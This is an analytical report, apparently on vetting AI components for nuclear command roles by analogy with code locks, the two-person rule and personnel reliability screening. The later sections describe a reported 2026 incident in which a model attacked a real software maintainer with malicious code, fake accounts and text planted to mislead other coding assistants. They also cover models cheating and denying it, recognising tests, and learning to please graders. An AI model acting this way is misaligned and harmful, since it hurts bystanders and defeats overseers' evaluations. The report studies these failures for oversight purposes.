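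AI is making formal proofs easier to produce. Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in Lean, a language that a computer can check. AI systems have since written checked proofs of research-level theorems. In *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, Bursuc and colleagues (2025) asked language models to write programs from formal specifications and prove that the programs met them. The models succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44 percent in a version of Rust and 27 percent in Lean. Most of the tasks were far smaller than an operating system. A failed attempt takes time but does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model can try again.

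Judging whether the specification is right is harder. Suppose it says only that the program must never send a pre-arm signal without the crew's consent. A program that never sends anything meets this specification, and a model might well write that program because it is the easiest to prove correct. The specification covers the "never" requirement but omits the "always" requirement, that the program send the signal when it should. Reviewers can look for such gaps by writing deliberately bad programs, including one that does nothing, and checking that the specification rules out each of them.

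Experience suggests that many of the errors left after formal verification will be in the parts that a proof relies on but does not check. In 2017 Fonseca and colleagues examined three formally verified distributed systems and found 16 bugs, all in the specifications, the verification tools or the unverified code that connected the systems to their surroundings. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software that repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The software met its requirements, so a proof that it met them would not have exposed the problem.

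People therefore have to write the specification, or at least understand every line of one that a model drafts. This is realistic for an interlock, a monitor or a program that fills in fixed message templates, since each has a short list of things it must and must not do. The approach cannot be used for the warning classifier, because nobody can write a complete specification for it.

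## Applying code locks and two-person rules

A proof that a program sends a pre-arm signal only when a crew member consents cannot show that the crew member had any right to consent. Nuclear forces use two older controls to guard against misuse by people. Permissive action links (PALs) keep a weapon from arming without a secret code, and the two-person rule keeps anyone from being alone with it. Engineers and officers devised both for people, so a reviewer has to work out how they apply when one of the parties is software.

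### One sentry with a carbine

By 1960 the United States had placed nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe, nominally under American custody. According to Steven Bellovin's history of permissive action links (PALs), hosted by Columbia University, an inspection team that included Harold Agnew of Los Alamos visited airfields in Germany and Turkey and found aircraft ready to take off with fully operational nuclear weapons on board and allied pilots in the cockpits. The only evidence of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry at the German airfield said he would shoot the pilot if the pilot suddenly tried to leave, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead.

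President Kennedy doubted whether such arrangements were legal. According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were under way. On June 6, 1962, Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (The White House, 1962). The memorandum committed the government to buy locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would use them.

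Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had set out four purposes that a lock might serve, each technically harder than the one before:

1. stop a single psychotic individual;
2. meet the legal and political requirements of US control;
3. prevent unauthorized use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in combat;
4. make a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it.

Wiesner thought existing measures at least partly met the first purpose, and the fourth would require weapons that destroyed themselves if anyone tried to bypass the lock. The available hardware was good enough for a start. Fitting it to every weapon in the program would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

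In the memo, Wiesner also answered the objection that locks would make weapons less dependable. He said the devices were simple and would not reduce a weapon's inherent reliability, but the weapon would not work if the code failed to arrive. Commanders at any level could hold the code. If necessary, the American custodian beside the weapon could hold it, which would restore the readiness and the degree of control that existed before the lock. How much a PAL centralizes control therefore depends on the people who manage its codes.

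### From combination locks to limited tries

The first devices were mechanical combination locks, some of which covered the socket for a plug needed to arm the weapon. The table combines Bellovin's history with Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997).

| Type | Code | Limit on wrong tries |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock | Three digits, later four so that two people could each know half | None |
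| Category A | Four digits | None listed |
| Category B | Four digits, which a crew could enter from the cockpit | In later versions |
| Category C | Six digits | Yes |
| Category D | Six digits, with several valid codes | Yes |
| Category F | Twelve digits, with several valid codes | Yes |

A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations. A thief who tried one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. If a six-digit lock allowed only five tries, the chance of guessing the code would be 1 in 200,000, however long the thief had the weapon. But the limit makes the "always" requirement harder to meet, because an authorized crew that kept mistyping could disable its own weapon.

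Designers always worried more about someone bypassing the lock than guessing the code. Someone could wire around the early locks, so engineers buried later ones deep inside the weapon and added a protective skin. In the category D and F designs, too many false codes or an attempt at bypass leaves the weapon inoperative until a plant rebuilds it. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes PALs more cautiously, as devices that "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts. If designers estimated that delay from how long skilled people would need to understand the circuits, they should estimate it again for skilled people using AI.

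The armed forces resisted the locks for years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. Bellovin reports that the military eventually accepted PALs because they gave commanders more freedom. Commanders could keep control of locked weapons even when they scattered them during a crisis to make it harder for an enemy to destroy or capture them all.

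Installation of PALs was slow. The Jupiter missiles in Turkey had none during the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy had the Joint Chiefs order the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without Kennedy's permission. In 1974, when two NATO members (presumably Greece and Turkey) fought each other, the US defense secretary learned that many tactical weapons still had no PALs. As late as 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe relied on mechanical locks.

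Kennedy's order did not cover the long-range forces. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963), in August 1963 the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility report before deciding whether to put code locks on the Minuteman, its new land-based missile. Bombers and land-based missiles eventually received separate coded systems, which sit outside the warhead and block arming or launch.

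Missile submarines went without any such device the longest. Bellovin's reasons are that capture at sea was unlikely, no foreigners had custody of the weapons, and messages might not reach a submerged boat. The Navy relied instead on a launch procedure that required several keys and most of the crew. In 1992, a federal commission recommended a device that needs a message from outside the submarine, and the Navy had the new system fully in place by October 1, 1997.

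### What the two-person rule requires

The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) currently requires Air Force units to mark out no-lone zones, where at least two authorized people must be present. Each must be certified under the program that screens people for nuclear duties, trained in surety, familiar with the task's surety requirements and assigned to perform the task. Each must also be able to "promptly detect an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure". Anyone who sees one must stop it immediately, and failing to do so is an offense under military law.

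The purpose of the two-person rule has become slightly more modest. In the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), the rule was meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot" perform a wrong act, whereas in the 2020 text it is meant to minimize and detect opportunities for such an act.

Several details show what kind of independence the Air Force wants:

- A violation occurs when a lone person has had the opportunity to tamper, whether or not they did anything.
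- The guard who controls entry to a zone cannot team up with someone inside it.
- Two people who hold only interim certification cannot form a team.
- An unqualified person may enter for a specific task, but only with a qualified team as escort, and the escorts must be able to recognize a wrong act.
- People with "Sigma 14" access, which covers knowledge of how someone might set off a weapon without authority, may not serve on a team that could reach one.

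Minuteman crews apply the same idea to launch. The National Park Service's *EWO Countdown* describes how a Cold War crew would first have verified the coded order and taken two keys from a small red safe. In public accounts, the crew also has to enable the missile before launching it, which an officer quoted in F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *The myth of the big red button* compares to cocking a pistol. The two officers then turn keys and operate switches together, which sends one "launch vote". A second vote normally has to come from another launch center or an aircraft, so two conspirators in one center are not enough to launch.

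### The dispute over eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s, claimed in his column *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (Blair, 2004) that the coded locks on the missiles had protected nothing for years. He wrote that Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, had set the locks to eight zeros so that they could not delay a wartime launch, and that crews had to check, as part of their checklist, that no other digits had been dialed in. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary who believed he had personally seen to the locks, told Blair he was "absolutely shocked and outraged". According to Blair, the locks were activated in 1977.

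The House Armed Services Committee later asked the Air Force whether this was true. *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (Nextgov, January 2014) reported the reply, which *Foreign Policy* had seen. The Air Force said that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman.

Blair (2015) answered with extracts from the Air Force's own documents. A technical manual in force in June 1973 specified that the code switches be set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist told a crew member to turn the enable switch but had no step for entering a code. A revised checklist included that step by March 1978. The command's official history for 1977 described removing the enable code from the launch centers to end their "independent launch capability". From then on, the crew would receive the code only in the message that ordered a launch.

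Neither party is neutral, since Blair went on to found Global Zero, which campaigns to abolish nuclear weapons, and the Air Force had its reputation to protect. Blair supplied the extracts, with page numbers that others can check. More importantly, if the extracts are accurate, the lock gave higher authority no control over the missiles until 1977, because the crews already had everything they needed to enable them.

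It is less certain that the code was literally eight zeros. The 1973 manual also says that turning the switch made a "secure code" available to the next panel. The zeros may have been that code, or they may have been a resting position that released a different code stored in the equipment. In the second case, the Air Force's sentence could be true and still mislead Congress about how the system worked. Nextgov's report also confuses matters by repeating the charge that the zeros violated the spirit of Kennedy's 1962 directive. If that directive was Memorandum 160, it applied to weapons in NATO commands, and the Pentagon had not yet decided about the Minuteman.

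Blair's two accounts also explain the 1977 change differently. The 2004 column emphasizes his own warnings about terrorists, while the 2015 paper points to Rivet Save, an economy measure that would have a smaller crew force serve more often and let one officer sleep during a shift. According to the official history, the modifications were to prevent an unauthorized launch while one crew member slept. This supports the 2015 explanation, that Strategic Air Command installed a real lock when the lock allowed it to save money. Blair adds that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, in breach of the two-person rule.

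### Malmstrom, October 1962

Officers in the Minuteman force had bypassed a control even earlier. The political scientist Scott Sagan found evidence that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana "jerry-rigged" their missiles during the Cuban missile crisis so that they could launch them immediately and independently. *Military 'bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis* (Connor) reported that this broke normal safety rules and made a launch possible without authorization from Washington.

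Air Force historian Hallsell (2022) confirms much of this in *Missile Crisis spurs untested ICBM usage*, writing that the wing had accepted its first missiles before Boeing's technicians finished testing them. Gen. Thomas Power, who led Strategic Air Command, ordered the wing's commander, Col. Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch them anyway. The airmen had to "kluge the system", and the first missile went on alert on the afternoon of October 27. Only the first group of missiles was ready, so there was presumably no second launch center to supply the other vote.

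Hallsell presents this as a success, while Sagan treats it as a danger. Both accounts say the airmen improvised, but Power's order shows that they were not acting on a whim. Neither suggests that anyone at Malmstrom intended to launch without orders. The improvised setup was dangerous because it depended on the crew's restraint at a very tense moment in the Cold War.

Andrus later said he was convinced "professional Airmen" could outsmart any weapon system yet invented. In both Minuteman cases, commanders responsible for keeping missiles ready treated a safeguard as an obstacle, and the people who worked with the equipment daily knew how to bypass it. Blair's account of the motive for the zeros rests on his own testimony, but it fits the Malmstrom order, the sleeping crews and the Joint Chiefs' early objections to PALs.

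The same pressure will act on controls around AI. Suppose the planning assistant requires an officer to confirm each assumption in a draft, and the headquarters grades its staff on how fast they produce options. Someone will look for a setting that confirms everything at once. If that setting exists, it will defeat the control as the row of zeros did. A reviewer should find out who can change such settings and what those people's superiors reward. It also helps if the control gives its users something they want, as PALs did by letting commanders disperse their weapons.

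### Programs that fail together

One way to extend the two-person rule to AI is to have a second model check the first. A copy of the first model does not satisfy the rule, because it was trained on the same data, including anything a saboteur put there, even if randomness makes some of the two models' answers differ. Comparing two copies can reveal little more than a broken computer or a file that someone altered on one machine.

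Separately developed programs ought to do better. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in a 1986 experiment on a task similar to the warning classifier's. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification without consulting each other, and each version had to pass 200 tests before it was accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

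Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs at least two programs failed together, roughly ten times as often as if their failures had been independent. On a few inputs, eight failed at once. The programmers were students working on a single task, so the factor of ten does not carry over to other software. The experiment does show that using separate teams doesn't guarantee independent errors.

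Programs can fail together without sharing a line of code, because some inputs are harder than others. Let *d* be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that one program fails is E[*d*], and the chance that two separately written programs both fail is

E[*d*²] = (E[*d*])² + Var(*d*).

If every input is equally hard, the variance is zero and the chance that both programs fail is the product of their individual chances. Suppose instead that 99 percent of inputs are easy and never cause a failure, while each program fails on 10 percent of the rest. Each program then fails on 1 input in 1,000. If the failures were independent, both programs would fail on 1 input in a million, but they actually do so on 0.01 × 0.1², or 1 in 10,000.

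Language models also share errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on the questions both got wrong.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | If wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
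| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more often when they came from the same company or shared an underlying architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when their companies and architectures differed. A customer who buys the two best models available may therefore get a pair that makes unusually similar mistakes. Using separate suppliers does not guarantee different mistakes. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any direct relationship between them.

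The random baseline exaggerates the problem somewhat because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people would probably also agree on them more than a third of the time. Kim and colleagues did not test people, but they cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that language models resemble one another much more than people do on creative tasks.

A reviewer needs to know how many errors get past the comparison. Suppose that two models each answer 10 percent of four-option questions wrongly, and that officers accept an answer only when the models agree. If the errors were independent and the wrong answers random, both models would be wrong on 1 percent of questions and would agree on a wrong answer on about 0.33 percent, or 1 in 300. If instead the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and the two then choose the same wrong answer 60 percent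 of the time, they agree on a wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 3 percent of questions, or about 1 in 33. The comparison still catches 70 percent of the first model's errors, but assuming independence in a safety case would understate the remaining risk ninefold.

Using one model to grade another has the same weakness. Kim and colleagues had the strongest model from each company grade other models' answers. The graders gave weaker models too much credit, especially ones from their own company, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have made the same mistake.

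### An AI in one of the two places

Under the Air Force's present rule, a two-person team consists of "individuals" whom a commander authorizes and military law can punish, so an AI could not join one. Someone might still propose changing the rule, because an AI watching a technician through a camera would not fall asleep, take a bribe or hesitate to report a friend. It might also notice a skipped step more reliably than a tired colleague.

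Replacing one of the two people with an AI would nevertheless defeat the purpose of the rule, which is to ensure that one person's decision is never enough. A technician working beside an AI would not need to persuade another person, only to find a trick the AI fails to detect. That trick would work every time, and at every site with the same model. The administrator who maintains the AI could also switch it off or alter it, and an administrator who worked in the zone would in effect be both members of the pair.

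The AI could safely be an additional observer. Two qualified people would remain responsible. The AI could alert them or a supervisor but could not approve anything on its own. Even then, the reviewer should monitor whether the two people check each other less carefully because they expect the AI to catch mistakes.

An AI agent that acts on equipment inside a no-lone zone needs a different rule. The closest existing rule lets an unqualified visitor do a specific job under escort. The escorts must be able to recognize a wrong act as it happens, which limits what the agent may do and how fast it may act. No pair of technicians could follow the maintenance model if it sent 200 commands a second to test equipment, but they could if it proposed one command at a time, in plain terms, and waited for their approval.

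The unit should also adopt the Air Force's focus on opportunity and treat an agent's unobserved access to a critical component as a violation, even if the agent's log shows nothing wrong. The same should apply to remote access for software updates, because an engineer who can change the agent remotely could act alone on anything the agent can reach.

The Air Force also keeps people with Sigma 14 information, which covers how to defeat a weapon's protections, away from the weapons themselves. The same restriction should apply to a model that developers trained on this information or that can look it up.

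### Who would hold the code

Planners have always had to compromise over how many places hold the codes, because spreading them widely weakens control, while keeping them in too few places means an enemy could destroy them all. Bellovin reports that PAL codes are fairly widely distributed, though not to the commanders of individual weapons, and that a much smaller group holds the codes that authenticate an order to use them. The codes that travel with the President identify the President and do not unlock anything.

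Copies of an AI custodian could survive in many places and release the code only under set conditions. This may not ease the compromise, because whoever wrote or altered those conditions would control the weapons. So would anyone who could deceive the AI into thinking the conditions had been met.

Splitting the code between an AI and an officer is not much better. It resembles the Air Force's practice of dividing a lock combination between two people, but an administrator who could read the AI's half would need only the officer's help, and an officer who could get into the AI's memory could act alone. A limit on wrong tries would not stop someone who had both halves.

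The 1977 change to the Minuteman is a better model. The code should not be kept where someone could misuse it, and should arrive there only with an order. The planning assistant should therefore never read or write a finished launch order that contains an unlock code. An officer should add the code on separate equipment after the assistant has finished, and no copy should go back to the assistant.

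### Whether approval is a second check

Most proposals for nuclear AI have a person approve what the software recommends, but that person is not automatically an independent check. The Air Force's test for a member of a two-person team applies well here. The member must be able to promptly detect a wrong act, and an officer who sees only a recommendation often cannot.

As an invented example, suppose that the planning assistant leaves out a permitted option in 1 draft in 100. An officer who lists the options from the commander's guidance before opening the draft might miss the same option 1 time in 20, so 1 draft in 2,000 would go forward incomplete. An officer who only reads the draft has no list to compare it with and might miss the omission 4 times in 5. Then 1 draft in 125 would go forward incomplete, only slightly better than the 1 in 100 with no officer. A headquarters could measure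 its own rates by removing options from practice drafts and counting how many its officers restore.

A two-person rule does not catch an error that both people make. Both members of a launch crew verify the same message, so neither could detect that a false warning had prompted it. Having a second officer approve the warning classifier's labels would likewise achieve little if both officers saw the label first and then looked for signs in the radar tracks that it was right. It would be better for one officer to assess the tracks without seeing the label, then compare results with the other. This takes longer, so a unit judged on speed will be tempted to show both officers the label.

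## Vetting an AI component as personnel are vetted

The two-person rule works only if both people are competent, sober and loyal. The US military tries to ensure this with the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP), which screens people for nuclear duties, watches them afterward and removes those who become unfit. The planning assistant would do work that staff officers do now, so a reviewer might ask whether the same program could vet it.

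### How the program works

The current rules are in the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), a manual last amended in 2022. The Air Force adds its own instructions in the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024). The program applies to service members, civilians and contractors. Allied countries whose personnel have access to US weapons must run an equivalent program.

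Whether the program covers a person depends on what their position would let them do. "Critical" positions combine access to a weapon or command system with technical knowledge. Pilots, missile crew members and technicians who replace warhead components hold such positions. "Controlled" positions, such as crane operator or guard, give access without that knowledge. A cook at the same base is outside the program. Some command-and-control posts form a special group. People in these posts may have both authentication codes and the means to transmit an order, or they may prepare targeting material or work on a part of the command system that has almost no backup. They also face random polygraph examinations (ClearanceJobs, 2025).

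Each unit has a certifying official, who judges whether a candidate is reliable. The official checks the candidate's security investigation, which the government repeats every five years, and reads the personnel file. Medical staff screen the health records. The official then interviews the candidate in person and may not do so as part of a routine orientation briefing. Candidates must also show that they can master the work, and everyone in the program takes drug tests. The official decides by making what the manual calls an "overall common sense judgment" about the whole person, not by using a score.

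Certification starts a period of continuous evaluation. The certifying official has to observe people frequently and draw on what supervisors and colleagues notice. Everyone in the program must report any behavior or circumstance of their own or another member's that may affect reliability. If someone has not been observed for a while, the official compensates with another interview, more drug tests or a check of police and credit records.

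An official who has doubts about a person can suspend them immediately, for up to three months at a time and a year in total, without accusing them of anything. Decertification is more serious. The official must give written reasons within 15 working days, and a more senior reviewing official must approve the decision. Decertification is mandatory on some grounds, including drug trafficking, the loss of a security clearance, and the official's loss of confidence in the person, which requires no proof of misconduct.

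Removals were common between 1975 and 1990, when the armed forces permanently removed about 66,000 people, according to Pentagon totals. The annual rate was 4.3 percent in 1975 (some 5,100 of about 120,000 certified people) and 2.9 percent in 1990 (roughly 1,900 of 66,500). Drug abuse was one of the leading reasons. The services still have to report their figures to the Pentagon every February, but public totals for recent years are scarce.

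In 2014, the defense secretary ordered reviews of the whole nuclear force after missile officers were caught cheating on tests. Reviewers found that the program had shifted from judging people toward keeping flawless paperwork for inspectors. The manual that followed in January 2015 makes the commander "exclusively accountable" for deciding who is fit and forbids the services from adding their own requirements. It also lets the services write separate reliability standards for the guards.

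### What the program misses

*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) treated the stability of the people who handle weapons as essential to preventing nuclear war. Screening may not secure that stability, because the program depends on candor but also penalizes it. Anyone who is diagnosed with alcohol use disorder, or whom colleagues suspect of suicidal behavior, faces at least a suspension. An officer who drinks too much or is severely depressed therefore has a reason to hide it and avoid the doctor. The department has reduced this disincentive in one case, by letting victims of sexual assault report confidentially and letting the medical authority recommend a suspension without revealing why.

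Predicting betrayal is harder than spotting alcoholism, because betrayal is so rare. Suppose the program has 20,000 people, two of whom would sabotage a weapon, and screening flags 90 percent of saboteurs and 5 percent of everyone else. It would flag about 1,000 loyal people and, on average, 1.8 saboteurs, so about 1 in 560 flagged people would be a saboteur. An official could not act on such a flag alone. The program is much better suited to removing people whose drinking, debts or illness make them unreliable, and officials must rely on the two-person rule for most of the remaining risk.

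Screening also does little about working conditions that wear down healthy people. Guarding weapons and watching radar screens is mostly boring, according to an analysis published by IPPNW (2023), a physicians' organization that campaigns against nuclear war. Software has a clear advantage here because it does not get bored or tired.

### Mapping the program onto a model

A person who did the planning assistant's job would probably hold one of the specially designated posts, because the job includes helping to prepare targeting material. The table lists a counterpart for each element of the program.

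| Element | Counterpart for the planning assistant | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Background investigation | Tracing the training data, the pretrained model and the people who supplied them | Nobody can read all the data, and suppliers often keep its sources secret |
| Health screening | Examining the network's internal activity | No method gives an accepted diagnosis |
| Interview | Evaluation with test prompts | Answers may not match conduct |
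| Proof of proficiency | Realistic planning exercises | Few exercises resemble the first day of a war |
| Continuous evaluation | Monitoring outputs and written reasoning | A monitoring model may share the assistant's errors |
| Duty to report | Requiring the assistant to flag its own errors and rule-breaking | It may not do so |
| Suspension | Switching to manual planning | Staff must still be able to plan without it |
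| Decertification | Withdrawing every copy of that version | All copies go at once |

A reviewer should assess the maintenance model and the warning classifier as equipment rather than as personnel, even though either could contain a trigger planted through poisoned data. Both turn measurements into scores, and their training is unlikely to make them respond to signs of testing.

Of the personnel vetting practices, background checks and withdrawal apply best to the planning assistant. Tracing the data can at least rule out a supplier who refuses to disclose anything. The "loss of confidence" standard is also worth copying, because engineers often cannot explain why a model misbehaved, and a commander should be able to remove it without waiting for an explanation.

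When a commander decertifies one officer, the others carry on, but if a fault forces the assistant's withdrawal, every headquarters with the same version loses it on the same day, possibly during a crisis.

### Where the likeness to a person fails

The program assumes that the person who passed the interview is the one who reports for duty. People usually change over months and in ways that colleagues can see, but a supplier can retrain a model overnight and ship it under the same name. Under the manual, an official who receives a transferred person must hold a new interview even if the records need no second screening. Any retraining of a model should count as the arrival of a new person with no record.

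Personnel vetting also assumes a shared psychology. The manual lists debt, heavy drinking, grief and small dishonesties as warning signs because, in long experience, they are associated with worse failures. Nobody has a comparable list for language models. A courteous, fluent answer is weak evidence of sound judgment in a model, because suppliers train models to produce such answers.

Finally, the prospect of prison or a ruined career deters people whom screening missed, but a reviewer has no reason to think it would deter a model. Training does reward a model for satisfying whatever scores its answers, though, which can teach it to behave well for the wrong reason.

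However, evaluators can interview a model 10,000 times, erasing its memory after each attempt and changing one fact before the next, which nobody can do with an officer. Copies of the same version will respond in the same way or with the same range of variation. An investigation of a serious incident in 2026 shows how much evaluators can learn from this kind of testing.

### The cybertesting incident of July 2026

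In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well AI agents could attack computer systems and had given them internet access to do so. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 targeted people who had nothing to do with the test. It submitted malicious code to a real software project, created fake accounts to pressure the volunteer who maintained it, and planted text meant to trick other AI coding assistants. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

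UK AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring the tests as they ran, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. To find out whether this was an honest mistake, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the scene in a simulation without internet access:

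1. They took the summary of earlier work that the model had when it was about to submit the code.
2. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.
3. They let one run continue the task and, separately, asked the model about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

After about four insertions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But its behavior did not change, and with all 16 insertions it continued the attack in every run observed. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

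Every clearly invalid argument that the researchers identified in the model's justifications supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, the model often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have the same file. The researchers call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training had favored finishing the task, although they lacked the training records to confirm it.

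For a certifying official, the most important finding is the gap between the models' answers and their conduct. Mythos 5 would have given the right answers in an interview and then done the opposite. Five of the other six models in this part of the study also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked, they answered that attacking would harm real people.

AI models look no more dependable in meeting the duty to report. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026), published earlier the same month, reported that all five models in another of the institute's studies had cheated on cyber tasks and that most would not admit it when asked. A unit should therefore keep its own record of what an assistant does rather than rely on the assistant's account.

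These were hacking exercises with the models' safeguards against cyberattacks switched off, so the rates are weak evidence of how often a planning assistant would break a rule. But the assistant would also work through long tasks toward a goal under constraints, so testers could use the same method on it, adding evidence that an option is forbidden and checking whether its drafts change as readily as its answers.

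### Models that recognize a test

Järviniemi and colleagues next ran eight models through 100 simulated cyber challenges. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent. The rate was 0.3 percent for Mythos 5's successor, Mythos 5.1, and zero for Claude Opus 5.5.

A drop from 60 to 0.3 percent between two versions with nearly the same name shows why one version's record should not carry over to the next. The drop may also overstate how much the newer model's conduct improved. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) was being tested in only 2 percent of runs, while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. The researchers could not tell how much of the improvement came from better conduct and how much from recognizing the test. According to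 XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about this.

AI models increasingly recognize when they are being evaluated. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

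Anthropic's own November assessment of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure. Investigators examined the model's internal activity for signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. They found such signs in 43 percent of audit transcripts, compared with 36 percent for Opus 5.5, 35 percent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the source of these figures, objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the model's behavior changes as a result. The objection is fair, because an official who reads "43 percent" still doesn't know whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

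A model that detects a test of its conduct may behave better than it would in service, while one that decides its surroundings are simulated may behave worse, because nobody seems to be at risk. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tools' results as fabricated in 89 percent of runs, so its 32 percent figure may overstate what it would do on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model believes its surroundings are simulated. In the July incident, after all, Mythos 5 called its targets simulated when they were real.

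Crews also recognize inspections and behave better during them. But colleagues see an officer on hundreds of ordinary days between inspections, and keeping up an act on all of those days takes effort. A model needs no effort to behave differently when its input looks like a test.

### Models that learn to please the grader

Much of recent models' training uses reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts and the training strengthens whatever scored well. Developers hope the model learns to do what they intended, but it may learn to do what the grader rewards, which is usually the same thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, presents a way to distinguish the two.

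Researchers trained two copies of one model, each on thousands of invented documents such as memos and news articles. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that values honesty. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies were then given a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If the model is guided by its developers' wishes, the first copy should keep the promise and the second should break it. The opposite should happen if it is guided by the grader.

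The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in its training.

| Saved version | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

More reinforcement learning had made the model much more sensitive to what it had learned about the grader. These versions had received no safety training and the study covers only coding tasks, so the percentages do not describe the products OpenAI sells, but the problem is general. If the grader in an ordinary evaluation rewards honesty, the late version looks more honest, because it breaks its promise 9 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the early version. An official comparing these scores would certify the late version, even though it is more likely to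 lie when the grader rewards lying.

The method also shows that a model can be tested in ways a person cannot. An investigator cannot give an officer false memories of what the promotion board rewards and see how the officer's behavior changes. A military buyer could ask for such a test before certifying a planning assistant, using one set of documents stating that headquarters grades drafts on speed and another stating that it grades them on completeness. The test would require access to the model's weights or the supplier's cooperation.

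### What a clean record is worth

Suppose that a planning assistant recognizes 96 percent of tests and behaves perfectly in those. In the other 4 percent, and in real service, it breaks a rule 1 time in 10. These rates are invented, apart from the 96 percent, which comes from the institute's test of a different kind of task. The chance that the assistant breaks a rule in any one test is 0.04 × 0.1 = 0.004, so the chance that it passes 300 tests without a fault is

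(1 − 0.004)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.30.

By the 3/*n* rule, 300 clean trials would show a failure rate below 1 percent. But the assistant's true failure rate in service is 10 percent, and because it recognizes most tests, it has a 30 percent chance of passing all 300 trials. It would take about 750 tests to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. If it recognized every test, no number of tests would be enough.

If an official initially thinks the assistant is equally likely to be sound or to be of this kind, then after 300 clean tests the official should still see about a 23 percent chance that it is of this kind (0.30/1.30). That is lower than the initial 50 percent, but nobody would give an officer access to targeting material with a 23 percent chance that the officer was unsound.

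A clean record in actual service is better evidence than a clean record in testing, because the inputs are real, but it would include no nuclear crisis. Running a thousand copies of the component builds up a service record quickly, but all of it is evidence about a single candidate.

Failed tests should therefore carry more weight than passed ones. One serious violation is enough to suspend that version of the model everywhere, even if its reasoning included the claim that the situation was a simulation. A clean record justifies keeping the assistant in a job where an officer can still catch its errors, but not connecting it to equipment that carries orders, the kind of access that certification gives a person.

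### Evaluators inside the companies

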